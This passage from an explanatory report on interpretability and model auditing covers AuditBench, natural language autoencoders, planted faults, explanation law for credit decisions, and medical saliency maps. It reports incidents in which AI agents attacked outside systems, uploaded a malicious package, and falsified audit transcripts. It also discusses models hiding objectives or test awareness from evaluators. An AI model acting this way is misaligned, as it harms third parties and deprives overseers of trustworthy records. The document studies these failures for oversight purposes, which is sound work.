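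This is good evidence that what an autoencoder finds depends on what its designers train it to explain, but weaker evidence that the method can find hidden faults. The ranking needs transcripts in which the fault is visible, and anyone reading them would notice the dessert. AuditBench's agent had to produce such transcripts itself. An auditor willing to read 20 descriptions would also easily find a feature ranked 12th. The method will miss a fault that all the reference models share, because it will look normal.

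*Natural language autoencoders* describe a model's activations in words, so the auditor does not have to interpret a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to write the description and another to reconstruct the activation from it. In their test on a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents with baseline tools, even without access to the model's training data. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool also indicated cases where the model recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. Such checks matter because the training requires only that the second model can reconstruct the activation from the description, not that the description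 is true.

### Investigations of real incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines cases in which its models attacked real systems during security exercises. Nobody had planted the faults behind these incidents. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Throughout, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning, and the investigators wanted to know whether it believed this.

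They used natural language autoencoders and a tool that measures how strongly an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. The results "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic gives these tools less weight than the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, partly because the autoencoders can make things up.

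The more informative evidence came from changing what the model read:

- During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly recognised signs of the real internet in about 1% of its actions. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems.
- Just before the model committed to uploading the package, the investigators added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model said that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, much as before.
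- When one line stated unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route.

These experiments are closer to occlusion than to anything in AuditBench. The investigators changed one part of the input and measured the effect on the output, although they called this resampling rather than attribution. They could do this because they already had the transcript and the harmful action. Attribution needs an output to explain, which is usually a weakness but doesn't matter after an incident.

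The investigation of another incident used no evidence from inside the model. In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in the 91-page report by the evaluation group METR. The investigators relied largely on about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. Henry takes this as an argument for reading activations. The forgeries do show the danger of relying on transcripts, but the evidence from Anthropic's investigation suggests that current interpretability tools might not have added much.

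### Judging tools by what they find

According to the *pragmatic view* of interpretability, researchers should judge a tool by whether it helps with tasks like these, and compare it with simpler alternatives. Casper and colleagues take this view and recommend building a toolbox rather than searching for a single best method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out a "pragmatic vision" in December 2025. Henry quotes the team's judgement that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents working through long tasks.

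The case for this view is strong, since AuditBench revealed weaknesses in sparse autoencoders that scores for their descriptions would not have shown. But the ranking of tools may change with newer models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. If that continues, black-box tools will have less written reasoning to examine, and a laboratory that dropped white-box methods because of their 2026 scores might regret it.

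A more serious objection is that planted faults may differ from natural ones and be easier to find. Casper and colleagues note that trojans create unusually strong links between trigger and response. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its activations, whereas a fault that emerges in ordinary training might be more spread out.

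Planting a fault can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to study, so a tool can fail a test partly because the test model is broken. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined two published collections of models with planted behaviours. In one, the models' conversation quality had fallen to about 86% of the original. When they planted the same rules by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In the other collection, the logit lens also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76 across 19 models).

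Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model with a planted fault still behaves like the original in other respects. They also suggest averaging its weights with those of the original model:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

Here W₀ contains the original weights, W₁ contains the weights after planting the fault, and q is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller q makes the model more natural but weakens the fault. The experiments used biases that a medical model might plausibly learn from real data, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. A bias of this kind would also be a better test for a bank's auditor than a fault that makes a model classify any image with a smiley face as a bullfrog.

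Natural faults can provide evidence too. One of the new methods in Casper and colleagues' trojan study also found mistakes that nobody had planted. Adding a picture of a cat could make the network label an envelope as a carton, and adding a young child could make it label a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. Anyone can confirm such a finding by making the same change to more images. Planted faults are still needed to estimate how many faults a tool misses, because nobody has a complete list of the natural ones.

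## Grounds for trust for users, regulators and developers

Auditors, loan applicants, doctors and regulators need different things from an explanation of a model. An auditor can plant a fault in the model and rerun an experiment, but an applicant who is refused a loan usually gets only a letter from the bank, and the law determines what that letter must include. A doctor has to decide whether to accept a model's advice, and a regulator must judge whether an advanced model is safe.

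### What European law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found their credit standing insufficient. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked, and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this means (Case C-203/22). According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used, and how.

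The right still applies when one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the same court held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the second company "draws strongly" on it.

The Court said that handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. It also said that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual, which is easy to calculate for the loan network from earlier sections. The table shows the effect of changing one entry at a time on the form of applicant A, whom the bank refused with a score of −2.

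| Change | New score | Decision | Shapley value of that entry (baseline of zeros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt falls from 1.5 to 0.4 times yearly income | 0.2 | Lend | −2 |
| Missed payments fall from 2 to 0 | 0 | Refuse | −1 |
| Years in the job rise from 1 to 6 | 1 | Lend | 0 |

A longer time in the job would have changed the decision, but a clean payment record alone would not. An applicant who saw only the Shapley values would worry about the missed payments and ignore the job. The scores help show which data the bank used, but they are much less useful for explaining how it used them.

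For a network this small, two sentences stating the rules for the burden and tenure neurons would answer both questions. Nobody can write such sentences about a large network, and sending the applicant a circuit diagram would probably be no better than sending the algorithm.

A list of the data used and a few counterfactuals therefore seem the most practical way to meet the Court's standard. The counterfactuals require only queries to the model, and they are true of the model itself rather than of a simplified copy. But the bank chooses which ones to report, so it could truthfully tell A that six years in the job would have been enough without mentioning the debt. The counterfactuals also wouldn't reveal that a network was inferring ethnicity from a postcode and a first name unless someone thought to change those entries.

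Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, which lets people ask whoever uses a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR will often take precedence.

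Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but its status is now unclear because a regulation published in July postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. The amending text on EUR-Lex does not change Article 86, but it postpones the section that classifies systems as high-risk, on which Article 86 depends. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which lawyers wrote and Microsoft promoted, lists credit scoring among the uses whose new date is 2 December 2027. Under the amending text, the AI Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. On a plain reading, a bank that keeps its 2026 model unchanged might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have to give one under the GDPR.

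### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

American lenders must tell refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the decision, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a circular about complex models, which concluded that a lender cannot excuse itself on the grounds that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). A later circular (CFPB, 2023) dealt with lenders who tick reasons on the agency's sample form even when none of them fits.

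Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025. It withdrew 67 guidance documents that day, and according to the NCLC (the National Consumer Law Center), it did so mainly because issuing guidance was no longer its policy. In its notice, the agency did not dispute the content of any of the documents. The duty to give reasons still applies because it comes from the Act and Regulation B.

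Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. The changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* include the end of the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. The article lists no changes to the notices, so the revision affects what a regulator can do with an explanation more than what the applicant receives.

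Attribution fits the American duty quite well, since a lender can report the entries with the most negative scores. The official interpretations of Regulation B have long allowed a lender to name a factor, such as "length of residence", without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. That standard is lower than the Austrian customer's, and scores can meet it without any account of how the inputs combine.

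Under the same interpretations, lenders that use scoring systems may compare an applicant with either the average applicant or applicants who only just passed. This choice of baseline can still change the principal reasons given for the same refusal, as it did for applicant A. Using the same comparison for everyone would at least make a lender's explanations consistent.

### Doctors and chest X-rays

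A doctor who reads an X-ray with a model's help has to decide whether to follow the model's advice on that X-ray. A saliency map seems well suited to this decision because the doctor can check the region it highlights for signs of disease.

In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested how well saliency maps locate disease. They compared eight saliency methods against networks trained specifically to mark the diseased area. The scores below combine the share of the diseased area that a map marks with the share of the marked area that is diseased, and the maximum is 1.

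| Condition | Eight saliency methods | Network trained to locate the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.024–0.224 | 0.404 |
| Pneumonia | 0.160–0.519 | 0.596 |

Five of the eight methods also failed a test with randomised weights on the collapsed lungs, and two failed it on pneumonia.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, which compared seven methods with radiologists on ten conditions. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven located disease significantly less well than the radiologists did. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes, which are presumably the ones where a doctor would most like help.

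These benchmarks measure whether a map highlights the regions a radiologist would mark, but a map can be faithful to the network without doing so. Suppose a network recognises collapsed lungs by the tube that doctors insert to treat them. A faithful map would highlight the tube and get a poor score, even though it exposed a serious fault in the network. Low scores therefore show that doctors should not use the maps to find disease, but not whether the maps misdescribe the network.

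In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised experiment on how AI models affect doctors' decisions. They recruited 457 hospital clinicians and showed each one written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They assessed two cases without a model, then six with one. In three of those six, the model was deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians saw heatmaps of what the model had used, while others saw only its predictions.

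| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, a difference that was not statistically significant. They should have been most useful in this case, because they gave clinicians a chance to see that the model was using the wrong information. The experiment used written cases rather than patients, so clinicians may have taken less care than usual. Still, the result is direct evidence against relying on a doctor with a heatmap to catch a faulty model.

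An explanation can also make people agree with a model faster without making them better at judging it. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians simulated advice on chest X-rays. Some saw the relevant part of the image marked, and others saw a more general explanation of how the system reached its advice. Marking the image made physicians more accurate when the advice was right. It also shortened the time they spent considering the advice, and this quicker agreement is good only if the advice is usually right.

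*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found over-reliance outside medicine, in tasks where people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and adding explanations made no significant difference. That average covers many kinds of task and explanation, so a good explanation may still help with a particular job, but whoever sells one should have to show that it does.

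Another reason for doctors to trust a model is that it is usually right. Erasmus and colleagues argue that accuracy should count towards trust, so complexity need not prevent anyone from assessing whether an accurate medical system is trustworthy. For a doctor with one X-ray and a few minutes, the model's error rate on similar patients is probably better guidance than a feature attribution map.

A functional account would be more useful to the hospital that buys the system. If its engineers learned that a group of neurons detects treatment tubes and raises the score for collapsed lungs, the hospital could stop using the model on patients who have not yet been treated. The same information would be of little use to a doctor looking at one scan.

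### Claims that a behaviour is absent

Regulators of advanced models face a harder task because they sometimes need to establish that something is absent from a model. In a May position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments increasingly expect evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, while the usual evidence comes from behavioural tests. A model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same test results as a model without one.

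The argument is easier to assess as a matter of probability:

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | hidden objective) / P(pass | no hidden objective)

Suppose a regulator thinks that 5% of comparable models have a hidden objective, and that sound models always pass. If the tests catch 90% of the faulty ones, a pass lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 5% to about 0.5%. If faulty models always detect the test and behave well, the probability stays at 5%. Seth and Sankarapu are right that more testing of the same kind doesn't help in the second case. But behavioural evidence is useless only if concealment almost always succeeds. Researchers can partly measure how often it does by planting objectives in models.

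Attribution does not fill this gap, because a model that has never displayed its hidden objective has produced no output to explain. Seth and Sankarapu apply the point to Article 14 of the AI Act, under which human overseers should be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output. The article sets no standard of faithfulness, so a bank could satisfy a permissive reading of it with saliency maps. (This article is among the rules postponed to December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring.)

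The table sets out what sort of evidence could support different claims.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The word "divorced" affected this refusal | Attribution, confirmed by changing the word |
| The model can give dangerous instructions | One test in which it does |
| These neurons infer ethnicity and affect refusals | A functional account, confirmed by interventions |
| The model's error rate differs by less than 2% between two groups | Behavioural tests on enough cases |
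| The model has no hidden objective | No single method; repeated failure to find one by several independent methods |

Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for bounded claims like the one about error rates. For the last kind of claim, they say evidence from inside the model is necessary but not yet sufficient.

In one study, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations caught 95–99% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. In another, activations showed a reasoning model's intention to refuse a request falling sharply partway through its reasoning, before it had written an answer. Neither result would be enough to establish that a behavior such as deception is absent, though. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 100 false alarms for every real case. The classifier also learns from known examples of deception,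 so it might miss an unknown kind.

Their other main example, the auditing game with four teams, is weaker because the team that failed lacked access to the training data as well as the model's internals. In AuditBench, the tools that most often found planted behaviours used only inputs and outputs. Internal evidence is worth having because it is a different kind of evidence, but it is not automatically stronger.

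### A trial of internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which a developer states a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses detailed requests for help with biological weapons. Besides ordinary refusal rates, the developer would supply three results:

- a classifier that detects from the model's activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal;
- an activation-patching experiment that identifies components the refusals depend on;
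- a comparison showing that this direction or circuit appeared during safety training rather than before it.

An independent verifier would repeat all three inside a secure computing environment, so that the weights never leave it. The verifier or another independent body would set the minimum standards in advance. For instance, the classifier would need to score at least 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The verifier would have a limited computing budget and would publish the outcome even if it could not reproduce the results.

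This is a sensible design, and setting the standards outside the contract prevents a developer from negotiating them down. However, the example concerns refusals, which anyone can also observe without examining the model's internals. The protocol requires a claim that the verifier can check on a set of new cases, and it is unclear how to write "has no hidden objective" in that form. Regulators would learn from the trial how reproducible internal evidence is, but their hardest question would remain mostly unanswered.

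Seth and Sankarapu take seriously the worry that regulators would replace one weak assurance with another that only looks more scientific. A classifier can give the same result every time without detecting the mechanism that matters. They answer that three independent kinds of evidence together are less likely to mislead than one alone. If the trial still fails, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove. They also name results that would change their minds, such as behavioural tests that routinely catch hidden objectives before release.

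Another reply is that regulators could avoid the question by relying on *AI control*, in which a developer shows that its safeguards would limit the damage even if the model were misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu answer that this supports a claim about the safeguards, while some laws concern the model itself. That objection matters less to a regulator who mainly wants to prevent harm, though the safeguards have to keep working.

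### Reviewing the explanations

Someone has to check a functional finding before a regulator relies on it. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of how small neural networks combine permutations, a task with an exact mathematical description. A third paper later showed that both accounts were partly right, but that the methods behind them had made them impossible to compare. Peer review did not settle how these small networks worked, so a regulator should not expect it to certify an account of a large language model.

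In their June 2026 proposal, Lan and colleagues call for continuous review. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms on a shared platform, including results too small for a paper, and would turn the lessons into guidelines. A further system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that a reader could see what else falls if one of them turns out to be wrong. Their initial guidelines for auditors are brief:

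| What can go wrong | What an auditor should look for |
|---|---|
| The explanation holds only for the data that produced it | Tests on different kinds of input |
| The researchers show only good examples | Random samples, with failures reported |
| The method would find something in any network | The same analysis on random networks |
| The evidence is only a correlation | Ablations or activation patching |
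| Patching results depend on the contrasting prompts | Several sets of prompts |
| An internal feature misses some cases of its concept | A count of the cases it misses |

They also mention a check that a circuit contains nothing superfluous. If F measures how far the circuit C departs from the behaviour of the whole model M, then removing any component k should make the match worse:

F(M, C without k) > F(M, C)

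This is useful for making a circuit smaller, but it also discards backup components, which an auditor must keep to find every route by which a network uses ethnicity.

Lan and colleagues do not want the guidelines treated as proof of correctness, and say that nobody should rely on an audit system until researchers have tested it in practice. They compare such a system to established standards, such as the minimum information that biologists report about experiments on gene activity. Those standards, like the checklist for attribution scores, make experiments comparable but don't guarantee that the conclusions are right. Since people can manipulate explanations of either kind, a reviewer also needs to reproduce the important results.

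### From queries to full weights

Reproducing a result takes access, and the two approaches differ greatly in how much they need.

| Evidence | Minimum access |
|---|---|
| Counterfactuals, LIME, Kernel SHAP | Sending inputs and reading the output scores |
| Gradients, Integrated Gradients | Gradients, normally calculated from the weights |
| Attention patterns, classifiers on activations, sparse autoencoders | Activations |
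| Ablation, activation patching | Permission to change activations during a run |
| Comparison before and after safety training | Weights from both stages |

Nobody can produce the evidence in the last row without the developer's cooperation.

Seth and Sankarapu use the term *audit gap* for the difference between the access a rule implicitly assumes and the access outside verifiers can get. They compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and examined seven of them closely. Each of the seven had a mismatch between assumed and available access for at least one claim. California's SB-53 was rated worst because it covers catastrophic risks but lacks the third-party safety determinations in an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. These ratings involve judgement, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 documents against the primary legal text.

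They based "available access" on the access evaluators routinely got under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, which was overwhelmingly behavioural. Some evaluators have since got more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

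These arrangements could make functional audits by outsiders much more practical, especially when the assessor specialises in model internals. They still depend on each company's consent, and an assessor working inside the company may not be allowed to run every experiment on the weights. Computing power also limits which experiments are possible. Seth and Sankarapu think that secure environments can already handle classifiers and some patching on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not full patching on models above about 400 billion.

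The ruling on the Austrian customer offers a way past banks' common objection that the requested information is a trade secret. A company that makes this objection must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases. An authority could therefore examine more of a bank's network than the applicant can, if its staff know what to look for.
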